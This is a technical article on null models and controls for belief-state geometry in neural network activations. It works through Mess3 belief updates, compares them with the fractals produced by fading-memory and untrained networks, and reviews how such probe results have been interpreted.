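# Null models and controls for belief-state geometry in neural network activations

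## Hidden processes, belief states and the shapes they predict

Belief-state geometry is the arrangement in space of all the beliefs an ideal observer could hold about the hidden state of a process. The idea comes from the mathematics of prediction, and since 2024 it has also been used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers train a small network to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process they designed. They calculate what the ideal observer would believe after each symbol, then look for the same arrangement in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and often find it. The shapes include triangles, tetrahedra and intricate fractals, and a common interpretation is that they are the network's own learned beliefs about the hidden state.

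Similar pictures can come from networks that have learned nothing, from a short memory of recent symbols, or from the method used to extract the picture. To judge a picture, we need to know what the theory predicts, how researchers extract the picture from a network, and what they want it to prove.

### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, emitting a visible symbol, called a token, with each move. The chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through three states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits either with equal chance.

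An observer who knows these rules but joins midway cannot tell which state comes next. The observer can assign a probability to each state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. Each probability starts at one third. If the next two tokens are 0 and 0, only a random bit followed by the fixed 0 could have produced them, so the observer now knows that the fixed 1 comes next. In this process, three tokens are always enough to identify the state, and the observer passes through at most seven distinct beliefs.

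A belief state fixes the probability of every possible continuation, not just the next token. An observer of the Zero-One-Random process gives 0 and 1 equal odds before seeing any tokens, and again after seeing 0 and then 1, when a random bit is due. But the observer can be certain that the token after next will be 0 only in the second case.

An observer's probabilities for three hidden states sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, the centre represents complete uncertainty, and the distance from a side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. The equivalent shape is a line segment for two states and a tetrahedron for four, and all these shapes are called simplexes. The belief geometry of a process is the set of points in the simplex that an observer can reach. For the Zero-One-Random process, this is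 seven points in a triangle. Belief geometry differs from any layout of the hidden states themselves. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), an experiment that hides an eight-state variable in ordinary-looking prose, treats the average activation for each state as separate from the belief geometry.

New tokens move the point by a fixed rule. For each token *z*, let T(*z*) be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *z*. With the old belief *b* written as a row of numbers, the new one is

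*b*′ = *b*T(*z*) ÷ (the sum of the entries of *b*T(*z*)).

The observer applies Bayes' rule once per token. For each destination state, the multiplication adds up the probabilities of every way of getting there while emitting *z*. The sum of these totals over all destinations is the probability the observer gave to *z* before seeing it, and dividing by that probability makes the new belief add up to 1.

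### Mess3 with numbers

Most of the research on belief geometry in networks uses one process, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, both labelled A, B and C. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a family with two parameters, one for how readily the hidden state changes and one for how reliably a state emits its own token. In the 2024 setting, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075. So a process in state A stays there and emits token A with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

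If the observer starts with a uniform belief and sees token A, the new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The hidden state may have moved, but the possible moves leave a uniform belief uniform.

Now token B arrives. The observer first accounts for a possible change of state. The probability of state A becomes 0.9 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.7725, and the probabilities of B and C become 0.11375 each. The observer then multiplies these by the probability that each state emits B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075), which gives about 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. These sum to 0.163, the probability that the observer had given to seeing a B, and dividing by that sum gives the belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

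| Tokens seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A, C | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.593 |

After seeing token A and then token B, an observer of Mess3 still assigns state A a probability of more than a third. An observer who had seen only the B would assign 0.85 to state B, so the earlier A still affects the belief. Its effect shrinks as more tokens follow but never disappears. No token in Mess3 reveals the state with certainty, so the number of distinct beliefs keeps growing with sequence length, whereas the Zero-One-Random process has only seven.

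### Why repetition gives a fractal

The update for token A maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller triangle. For Mess3, the smaller triangle has corners at about (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), and covers roughly 35 per cent of the original area. Tokens B and C produce triangles of the same shape, turned toward their own corners. Neighbouring triangles overlap a little near the middle of each side, but the three leave a hole around the centre of the original triangle. The centre assigns probability 1/3 to each state, whereas after any token the observer assigns at least 0.373 to the state of that name.

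The next token applies the same three maps to a figure that already has a hole. Each small triangle now has a hole of its own, and after another token so do the nine smaller triangles inside them. Renormalising distorts the copies somewhat, but the pattern of parts within parts repeats at every scale, which makes the figure a fractal.

*Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) formalizes this by treating belief updating as an iterated function system, a set of maps applied one after another. Each token has its own map, and the probability of applying it depends on the current belief. If every map shrinks distances under a suitable measure, the visited beliefs settle on a single limiting set wherever they began. Jurgens and Crutchfield use a distance based on log odds, for which a formula by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff gives the worst-case shrink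 factor. For Mess3 this factor is 17/19 for every token, so after two observers with different beliefs see the same token, their beliefs are at most about 0.89 times as far apart as before. The emission probabilities cancel out of the calculation. The beliefs move closer because the hidden state may have changed, which makes earlier disagreements about it less relevant.

HMMs typically have infinite sets of beliefs, a result that Jurgens and Crutchfield trace to the mathematician David Blackwell's work more than half a century earlier. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017), which Shai and colleagues cite as their source for Mess3, notes that these beliefs often lie on a Cantor set, a set of points with gaps at every scale. The paper also estimates fractal dimensions, which measure how fast the number of small boxes needed to cover a set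 grows as the boxes shrink. Two of its three examples had estimated dimensions of about 1.8 and 1.9, compared with 2 for a filled triangle.

None of this involves a neural network. The fractal is a property of the process and the rule for updating beliefs about it.

### Finding the shape in a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models encode causal direction, describes it as the running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. All the information that later layers have about earlier tokens must pass through the residual stream.

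To find out whether a network's activations contain a given quantity, researchers use regression to fit a linear map, called a linear probe, from the activations to that quantity. The probe does not change the network.

Shai and colleagues applied this to Mess3. Their transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. They trained it only to predict the next token of freshly generated sequences, then ran it on all possible input sequences, including the 59,049 full-length ones (three possible tokens at each of ten positions). For each input and position, they recorded the activation vector *a* after the last layer and computed the belief *b* with the update rule. They used ordinary least squares to find the matrix W and offset *c* that brought W*a* + *c* closest to *b*. Because the three probabilities in each belief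 sum to 1, this amounts to choosing the two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional cloud of activations that best lines up with the correct beliefs.

The view showed the fractal, including its holes. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on the scale of the triangle. The network had received only tokens, never beliefs or hidden states.

Shai and colleagues argue that a good predictor must distinguish any two pasts with different futures, even when both give the same next-token probabilities, because the difference may matter later. This argument covers what information a network needs, but not how the network stores it. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts another process perfectly even though its beliefs are not arranged linearly. The linear arrangement found for Mess3 was therefore an empirical result that the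 theory suggested but did not guarantee.

Piotrowski and colleagues later recovered the Mess3 geometry from the final activations of a one-layer transformer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the beliefs. They also found a second fractal between the attention step and the rest of the layer. It was visibly different from the belief geometry, so a fractal in the activations need not be the belief fractal. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged five hidden processes, three of them copies of Mess3, into one stream of tokens and used regression to recover all five geometries from a single network.

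### Null models and the three claims

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In a small demonstration, a language model with entirely random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations predicted, to some degree, whether a review was favourable.

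The random network in that demonstration is a null model, meaning a network, dataset or procedure that lacks the claimed property but keeps the other features that might produce the same result. If the analysis returns the same picture for the null model, the picture is not evidence for the property. The right null model depends on the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several besides full randomisation, including networks with only one block of weights reset and checkpoints from partway through training. It stresses that they help answer different questions. A picture like the one from Mess3 may have to support three separate claims.

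The most modest claim is that the shape can be recovered, meaning that some linear map takes the activations to the right beliefs. The regression might produce the shape by itself, since it has 64 numbers per input to work with and a target that already has the desired shape. Shai and colleagues tested for this with held-out inputs and shuffled beliefs, but the results of these controls would be much the same whether the network had learned the arrangement or had it before training.

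A stronger claim is that training put the shape there. Testing it requires an untrained control, which is a network of identical architecture with its initial random weights, and a history baseline, which is a readout that gets only the last few tokens and no activations. Shai and colleagues compared checkpoints from different stages of training and saw the fractal sharpen. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on four-state HMMs until they predicted almost as well as the ideal observer. Where the tokens revealed most about the hidden state, a linear probe accounted for 92.5 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs. The average error, measured as a divergence between distributions, was 0.029 for the probe on the trained network, 0.032 for the probe on the untrained one and 0.027 for a readout of the last four tokens. The beliefs were recoverable, but these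 results do not show that training put them there.

The third claim is that the network uses the shape. The output of any network that predicts Mess3 well tracks the ideal observer's belief, because the correct forecast depends on that belief. It remains open whether the network's later computation uses the directions that the probe found. Even an accurate probe cannot settle this. Testing it requires an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as the claimed meaning predicts. Shai and colleagues said that they "did not directly test" the idea that these representations serve to carry out Bayesian updating. Simplex, the research organisation to which several of them belong, was less careful in a 2025 overview of its work, writing that "transformers discover they need to maintain probabilistic beliefs about hidden states", which asserts that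 transformers learn these beliefs and suggests that they use them.

Information can stay recoverable after a network has largely stopped using it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on HMMs whose hidden state had two parts, then trained them further on a task for which only one part mattered. They measured use by swapping histories that differed only in the irrelevant part and checking whether the network's choice changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the portion of the irrelevant information that bears on the next token was still 98 per cent as recoverable as before, but the network's choice was only 15 per cent as sensitive to the irrelevant part.

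The reverse combination also occurs. In the same easy setting where X's probe did no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, X swapped activations between sequences in the trained network. Swapping in an activation assigned to a different hidden state shifted the output about 27 times as much as swapping in one assigned to the same state. The analysis assigned states by sorting activations into four clusters, which is much coarser than a belief, so the swaps do not show that the network uses the belief geometry in detail. They do show that a failed test of learning does not settle whether the network uses the probed information.

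## How a fading memory of tokens produces self-similar shapes

The maps that shrink the triangle of beliefs in Mess3 come from Bayes' rule, but other shrinking maps produce fractals too. A system with only a fading memory of recent tokens and no information about the hidden process also produces a fractal. Any network that predicts sequences from context needs some memory of earlier tokens, so a fading memory is an obvious null model for the Mess3 fractal.

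### A fractal without beliefs

Assign each of three tokens to a corner of a triangle and place a point at the centre. Whenever a token arrives, move the point part of the way toward that token's corner. If *r*(*t*) is the position after *t* tokens and *x*(*t*) is the corner of the latest token, the rule is

*r*(*t*) = ρ*r*(*t*−1) + (1−ρ)*x*(*t*),

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old position that survives. At ρ = 0.5 the point always moves halfway. The latest token then has a weight of one half in the new position, the token before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

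*Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, describes a family of simple predictors built on this rule, called fractal prediction machines. Such a machine groups nearby points and counts which tokens followed the points in each group. It learns the counts from data, but the rule that moves the points is fixed in advance.

We can write each position, like a belief, as three weights that sum to 1. The centre is (0.333, 0.333, 0.333). Token A halves all three weights and adds 0.5 to the first, which gives (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). If token B follows, it halves the weights again and adds 0.5 to the second, which gives (0.333, 0.583, 0.083).

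| Tokens seen | Fading memory, ρ = 0.5 | Mess3 belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| A, A | (0.833, 0.083, 0.083) | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) |
| A, B | (0.333, 0.583, 0.083) | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
| A, A, B | (0.417, 0.542, 0.042) | (0.540, 0.423, 0.037) |

After A and then B, the two columns differ by at most about 0.03, although the fading memory contains nothing about Mess3. The columns match less well in the other rows.

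The move toward corner A maps the whole triangle to a half-size copy in that corner. As in Mess3, the three copies leave a hole in the middle, and further tokens put smaller holes inside each copy. The result is the Sierpinski triangle, a well-known fractal. A single point can draw it by moving according to randomly chosen tokens and leaving a mark at every position after the first few, a procedure programmers call a chaos game. The tokens do not have to be equally common. Mess3 tends to repeat tokens, which puts more marks near the corners, but it can emit any sequence, so a fading memory of Mess3 data with ρ = 0.5 also traces the full Sierpinski triangle.

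The Sierpinski triangle consists of three half-size copies of itself, so halving the size of the boxes used to cover it triples the number needed. Its fractal (box-counting) dimension *d* therefore satisfies 2^*d* = 3, which gives *d* = log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.585.

When ρ is below 0.5, the copies separate, and the dimension is log 3 ÷ log(1/ρ), which equals 1 when ρ is one third. Above 0.5 the copies overlap, and at two thirds the central hole closes. When ρ is about 0.626, the minimum weight on A after token A is 0.374. This is also the minimum probability that the Bayesian observer of Mess3 can assign to state A after that token. The fading-memory maps and the observer's update maps therefore leave the same central hole when each set is applied once to the full triangle.

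### Why recent tokens determine the position

Take two histories that begin differently but share their last *n* tokens. Let *r* and *r*′ be their positions just before the shared tokens begin. The first shared token, with corner *x*, moves them to ρ*r* + (1−ρ)*x* and ρ*r*′ + (1−ρ)*x*. Subtracting one from the other cancels *x* and leaves ρ(*r* − *r*′). Each further shared token multiplies the difference by ρ again, so

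final distance = ρ^*n* × (distance between *r* and *r*′) ≤ ρ^*n* × (diameter of the state space).

At ρ = 0.5, two histories with the same last ten tokens end less than a thousandth of a side length apart. Tiňo and colleagues prove the same bound for any set of maps, including nonlinear ones, if each map reduces every distance to at most ρ times its original value.

This bound explains the clusters within clusters. All histories that end in B land in the half-size triangle at corner B, and those that end in A and then B land in a quarter-size triangle inside it, on the side nearest A. The last token determines the half-size triangle, the token before it determines the quarter-size triangle, and so on back through the history. The clusters form whether or not the shared tokens help with prediction. Tiňo and colleagues show that recurrent networks, which take their own previous state as input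 at each step, usually start training with weights small enough for the bound to apply, so such clusters can appear before the network has learned anything.

Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, turn the same reasoning into bounds on dimension. They consider tokens produced by moving around a finite diagram of states, where the number of possible sequences grows by a factor *g* with each extra token. Let *s* be the strongest shrink factor of any map and *w* the weakest, so that *s* ≤ *w* < 1. Then

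log *g* ÷ log(1/*s*) ≤ dimension ≤ log *g* ÷ log(1/*w*).

The upper bound needs only that every map shrinks distances. The lower bound also requires the pieces produced by different tokens to be separate, because overlapping pieces need fewer boxes. With three tokens in any order and ρ = 0.5, both formulas give 1.585. (The pieces of the Sierpinski triangle touch at single points, so it narrowly misses the condition for the lower bound, but the value is still correct.)

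The logarithm of *g* is a form of entropy that measures how much variety the token source produces. The dimension of the picture therefore depends on the variety of the input and the rate of forgetting. With a suitable rate of forgetting, a network could match the dimension of a belief fractal without representing beliefs.

### Where beliefs differ from a fading memory

Belief updating also places histories in nested groups according to their most recent tokens. For Mess3, each shared token multiplies the gap between two beliefs by 17/19 in the worst case, measured in the log-odds distance of Jurgens and Crutchfield. Halving the gap can therefore take more than six shared tokens, but it shrinks toward zero as the histories share more.

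The difference is visible in Euclidean distance, measured here in units of the triangle's side length. In the fading memory with ρ = 0.5, the points for the histories "A" and "A, A" are 0.144 apart, and any further token halves the gap to 0.072. In Mess3, the beliefs after these two histories are 0.108 apart. Another A shrinks that gap to 0.011, about a tenth of what it was, but a B widens it to 0.178.

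The B separates the beliefs because it arrives when the observer is close to changing which state it considers more likely. After one A, a B makes state B the more likely one, at 0.593. After two As, the observer is so confident in state A that it treats the B more like a stray token, and state A keeps a probability of 0.540. A fading memory with ρ = 0.5 gives at least half its weight to the latest token in both cases. In log-odds distance the beliefs do move closer, from 1.92 to 0.76, and by the same amount whether the next token is A or B. The clusters still nest, but they differ greatly in size and shape in the triangle.

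No linear probe can turn a single fading memory into the exact Mess3 beliefs, whatever the value of ρ. A probe can rotate, stretch and shear a picture, but it keeps parallel lines parallel. In a fading memory, the line from "A, B" to "A, A, B" is always parallel to the line from "A" to "A, A", but in the Mess3 beliefs the two lines point in different directions.

Several memories that fade at different rates would be harder to rule out. A linear readout of them adds up a separate contribution from each past token, so changing an early token shifts the result by the same amount whatever tokens follow. Mess3 beliefs nearly satisfy this condition after two tokens. Changing the first token from B to A moves the belief by (0.382, −0.342, −0.040) if the second token is A, and by (0.342, −0.382, 0.040) if it is B. The two shifts differ by only about 0.07 of the triangle's side length, and a fitted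 probe would spread that mismatch over several points, so the plot could look right even if the network did not follow the belief update rule.

### When different histories merge

When ρ is below 0.5, a fading memory maps different histories to different points. The three pieces are separate, so we can tell the last token from the position. Undoing that token's move gives the previous position, which gives us the token before it, and so on. With unlimited precision, we could recover the whole sequence from one point.

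Belief updating often discards information about the past, and *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) measures how quickly this happens. Different histories can lead to the same belief because two tokens have identical maps, the ranges of two tokens' maps overlap, or one token's map sends several beliefs to the same belief. The ambiguity rate is the uncertainty that remains about the previous belief and the latest token once we know the current belief. When it is zero, every history has its own belief, and storing beliefs is no better for prediction than storing the histories.

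The dimension of a belief set also depends on the ambiguity rate. For a process with two hidden states, the dimension is the difference between the average uncertainty about the next token and the ambiguity rate, divided by the average logarithmic rate of shrinking. Without the ambiguity rate, which corrects for merging, this formula has the same form as the bounds for a fading memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield conjecture a similar formula for processes with more hidden states.

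One of their examples has two hidden states and two tokens, a triangle and a square. A square always reveals the hidden state, so the belief depends only on how many triangles have arrived since the last square. The beliefs form a set of isolated points that converge to a limit, and this set has dimension zero. The only restriction on the sequences is that two squares never occur in a row, so the number of possible sequences grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each token. As a result, the null model, a fading memory with ρ = 0.5, produces a fractal of dimension 0.69 from the same data, even though the beliefs do not form a fractal.

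*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) describes two parameter settings at which Mess3's beliefs do not form a fractal. If the next hidden state is equally likely to be any of the three, the latest token alone determines the belief, so only three beliefs occur. If every state emits every token equally often, the tokens carry no information about the state, so the belief never changes. In both cases the tokens are independent and equally likely, so a fading memory of them still produces the full Sierpinski triangle.

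The same paper gives a three-state HMM whose belief set is the Sierpinski triangle. At the standard setting, each token moves the belief halfway to a corner, which is the rule for a fading memory with ρ = 0.5. Each token has a probability of one third whatever the observer believes, so earlier tokens don't help predict later ones, and a network trained on this process would have nothing to learn from context. If it kept a fading memory anyway, a linear probe would recover the correct beliefs perfectly. In a two-state example, the tokens are coin flips that no history helps to predict, and the beliefs form a Cantor set.

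Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to check for. Mess3 in its 2024 setting is not one of them, because any two different beliefs about it give different probabilities for the next token. But the examples show that an exact match with a belief fractal is evidence of learned prediction only if the beliefs affect the predictions.

### The dispute over the Mess3 picture

When Shai and colleagues first posted the Mess3 result on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, a commenter advised readers to moderate their excitement and wrote that the fractal was "largely an artifact of how the data is visualized". The commenter knew of similar shapes from chaos games and suspected that some step between the activations and the image was turning smooth data into a fractal. They added that a direct linear projection would settle the matter.

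Adam Shai replied that this was exactly right, and that the regression had not even needed a constant offset. He said the team chose Mess3 because its belief set is a fractal, which makes the prediction harder to satisfy by accident, although a randomly chosen HMM will often have a fractal belief set too. The commenter withdrew the objection.

The reply answers the commenter's charge that the plotting created the fractal, because a linear map cannot create a fractal from a smooth set of activations. But the commenter was right to be suspicious of chaos games, because the reply does not rule out a fading memory, which would also appear through a linear projection. If fractal belief sets are common, and fading memories also produce fractals, then finding some fractal in a network is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

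The critic then co-wrote an explainer, *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, which describes Bayesian updating as a chaos game in which the observations choose the moves. It calls the fractal "baked into any Bayesian-ish system" that tracks the hidden state. On this view, the surprise is that the probabilities form a fractal, and finding them in the activations adds little to it. The mathematics supports the broader conclusion that a non-Bayesian system can produce a fractal too.

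A smaller exchange in the same thread is more useful for judging pictures. The critic and a collaborator calculated the belief set themselves and got a fractal whose three main parts did not overlap, unlike those in the post. They asked whether they had the right parameters. Shai supplied the values actually used, and the overlap appeared. The distances between the parts revealed the error, but self-similarity and the three nested parts could not have, because both pictures had them.

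Fractal dimension can be just as uninformative, because it doesn't measure how much of the triangle the beliefs cover. Jurgens and Crutchfield find that when Mess3's tokens reveal almost nothing about the hidden state, the belief set occupies a tiny area, but its dimension approaches 2, the same as that of a filled triangle.

Any fading memory of the token sequence produces nesting, so nesting is weak evidence of beliefs. Simplex (2025) wrote that the predicted geometry is "not given directly by the structure of the token sequences", which is true of the exact positions, since they depend on how the hidden process moves and emits tokens, but not of the nesting. Exact distances are stronger evidence, especially where the belief update departs from a fading memory, as when a B follows two As. They also help distinguish the belief fractal from the intermediate one that Piotrowski and colleagues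 found in the same network. The typical error of 0.02 that Shai and colleagues obtained for Mess3 is therefore hard to interpret without the error of a probe fitted to a fading memory of the same sequences.

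## Untrained networks as a null model

An untrained control has the random weights that training starts from, but its activations still depend on the tokens. In the 1990s, researchers found that this dependence can look much like learning in recurrent networks.

### Grammar states in a random recurrent network

In the late 1980s, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a small recurrent network to predict letters in strings from the Reber grammar. The grammar is a diagram of numbered states joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and any path from start to end spells a valid string. The researchers credited training for the clusters in the network's internal states, but their own diagram of the network before training already showed clusters, grouped by the most recent letter.

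Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, left out the training altogether. Kolen's network had a state *s* of just two numbers, which each letter updated by the rule

*s*′ = *g*(*Ws* + *v*),

where *W* is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix, *v* is a pair of numbers specific to the letter, and *g* squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Kolen drew *W* and *v* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through the network, and plotted the resulting states separately for each state of the grammar. They clumped together by grammar state, although the network had never had a task.

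The last two letters of a Reber string almost always determine the grammar state. The random maps in an untrained network usually shrink distances, so they group histories by their most recent letters. When the maps for different letters send activations to regions that don't overlap, the grammar states appear as clusters without any training. An exception in Kolen's cluster diagram supports this explanation. Strings ending in P and then V can be in state 4 or state 5, and the random network placed the two groups side by side, in line with their shared letters rather than their grammar states.

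Kolen got the same kind of result from a second type of recurrent network, with a separate matrix for each letter. Kolen also pointed out that when a random network's states form clusters, someone can always construct an output function that gives each cluster the correct grammar label. A probe fitted to known hidden states does much the same thing, so its success on a trained network should be compared with its success on a random one.

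### Useful predictions from untrained networks

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how useful a random network's clusters are for prediction. Their predictors work like fractal prediction machines but use an untrained network instead of the hand-designed rule. They divided the network's activations into as many as 300 regions and predicted new sequences from counts of the symbols that had followed each region.

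They tested this on two sources with four symbols each. One was a record of changes in a chaotic laser's intensity. The other consisted of nested strings, in which every 1 or 2 in the first half requires a matching 3 or 4 in the second half, in reverse order. For comparison they used a variable-length Markov model, which predicts from the most recent symbols and uses older ones only in contexts where they improve the prediction. The table gives the average surprise per symbol, on a scale where uniform guessing scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0.

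| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Counts on an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The untrained network with its table of counts achieved about 97 per cent of the trained network's improvement over guessing on the laser data, and two thirds on the nested strings. No finite memory can handle unlimited nesting, and training on the nested strings brought the score close to 0.477, which the researchers calculated as the best possible. They advised always comparing a trained network with two "null" base models: a variable-length Markov model and a predictor extracted before training.

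In an echo-state network, introduced by Herbert Jaeger, a large recurrent network keeps its random weights, and ordinary regression trains only a linear readout. The recurrent network must have a fading memory, meaning that its starting state eventually stops affecting its activations. An untrained recurrent network with a linear probe is therefore an echo-state network whose target is the belief state. A low probe error would mean the method worked, but it would not be evidence that the recurrent network had learned about hidden states.

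*Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* (Tiňo and colleagues) explains why the method can work so well. With *A* possible symbols, there are *A*^*L* windows of length *L*. If a randomly initialised recurrent network has at least that many dimensions, the states it reaches after these windows are almost surely linearly independent, so a linear readout can assign any value to each window. With three possible symbols, 27 dimensions are enough for windows of length three and 81 for windows of length four. A 64-dimensional state is therefore too small for arbitrary assignments to windows of length four, but an approximate fit to beliefs needs fewer dimensions because beliefs change smoothly with the history.

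### What an untrained transformer computes

A transformer has no recurrent state that fades from one token to the next. It gets information about earlier tokens through attention, which computes a score *s*(*t*, *j*) for how strongly position *t* should draw on each position *j* up to and including *t*. The weight on position *j* is

exp(*s*(*t*, *j*)) ÷ (the sum of exp(*s*(*t*, *i*)) over all positions *i* up to *t*).

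If the initial weights are small, the attention scores are close to zero, their exponentials are close to 1, and each of the *t* positions gets an attention weight of about 1/*t*. The attention step then roughly averages the inputs so far and multiplies the average by a random matrix.

Each position starts with a token vector plus a position vector. For three tokens with vectors *e*(A), *e*(B) and *e*(C), the average is

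*f*(A)*e*(A) + *f*(B)*e*(B) + *f*(C)*e*(C) + (the average position vector),

where *f*(A) is the fraction of tokens so far that were A. The three fractions are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are a point in a triangle. After A, A, B and C the point is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The transformer adds the result to what the residual stream already contains, which is the current token and position. An untrained transformer thus provides a linear probe with a simplex from the start, although this simplex represents token frequencies and not beliefs.

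The running average is a version of the fading-memory rule in which a share 1 − 1/*t* of the old position survives. That share rises toward 1, so each new token moves the point less than the one before, and all tokens so far count equally. The average also discards order. At position ten, the 59,049 possible Mess3 sequences produce only 66 sets of token counts, or 165 combinations of counts and current token. "A, B, C" and "B, A, C" give the same average and end in the same token, but their Mess3 beliefs are 0.10 of the triangle's side length apart, so one layer with exactly uniform attention cannot reproduce the fractal.

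A second layer recovers some of the token order because it averages vectors that already contain running averages, which gives early tokens more weight. At position ten, the first token has a weight of 0.293 and the tenth a weight of 0.01. A probe can combine the two layers, for example by doubling the first average and subtracting the second. The resulting weights rise from −0.09 for the first token to 0.19 for the tenth, which provides a crude record of recent tokens. Further layers give the probe more weightings to combine.

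Between attention steps, each layer passes every position's vector through a set of simple nonlinear units. The Mess3 transformer had 256 per layer, and each one outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit's weighted sum happened to be *f*(A) + *c* − 1, where *f*(A) is the fraction of As and *c* is 1 if the current token is B and 0 otherwise. The unit would output *f*(A) when the current token is B and zero after any other token. A probe could use this output to weight earlier As differently after a B. Belief updating requires this, and a weighted sum of past tokens cannot do it. A single random unit is unlikely to compute exactly this function, but regression can search for a useful mixture of hundreds of them. Their outputs are all compressed into the 64 dimensions of the residual stream, which limits how many mixtures the probe can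 separate.

How close attention is to uniform depends on the size of the initial weights. Two attention weights differ by about 10 per cent if their scores differ by 0.1, and by about 65 per cent if their scores differ by 0.5. Layer normalisation also complicates the averages by rescaling each vector. Both effects can give an untrained network more information about order than this idealised version has.

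### Beliefs in trained and untrained transformers

X's *Markovian Circuit Tracing* applied the same analysis to trained and untrained transformers, using hidden Markov models with four states and six tokens. The transformers had two layers, four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. X kept the transition probabilities between hidden states fixed and varied how much the tokens revealed about those states. The first state emitted its most common token 78 per cent of the time in the easy setting, 45 per cent in the medium setting and 24 per cent in the hard setting. X trained five networks per setting, each with a different random seed, for a total of 15.

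The belief in these experiments is the ideal observer's probability for each hidden state just before that state emits the token the network has to predict. X fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and measured its error on held-out sequences by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The history baseline used the last four tokens.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
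|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference to the probe's error in the medium and hard settings, and X did not consider the small difference in the easy setting reliable. The last four tokens gave a lower error than the trained network in every setting, and in the hard setting their error was about a seventh as large. Tokens reveal little in the hard setting, so the correct beliefs barely change and even a poor guess has a low error. The share of variance that the trained network's probe explained fell from 92.5 per cent in the easy setting to 84.9 per cent in the medium setting and 77.7 per cent in the hard setting.

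These comparisons depend on how much the trained networks had learned. X stopped training once a network's average surprise per token was within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer's (a nat is the unit of surprise based on natural logarithms). In the hard setting, a model that ignored context and used only the overall token frequencies would have met this threshold. We can calculate from the published probabilities that even knowing the current hidden state would improve predictions of its token by only about 0.019 nats over using those frequencies, and past tokens provide less information than the state itself. The trained networks ended 0.0190 nats above the ideal, which is no better than a model that ignores context. In the medium setting, knowing the previous token alone improves predictions by about 0.04 nats, so a shortfall of nearly 0.02 is considerable there too. These particular networks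 had no clear advantage over their untrained copies in the belief results, but a network trained for longer might have had one.

X also tested whether the hidden state's transition probabilities could be estimated from the activations. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state using labelled data, and counted how often held-out sequences passed from one cluster to another. The table gives the KL divergence between the true and estimated probabilities.

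| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Last four tokens | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.367 |

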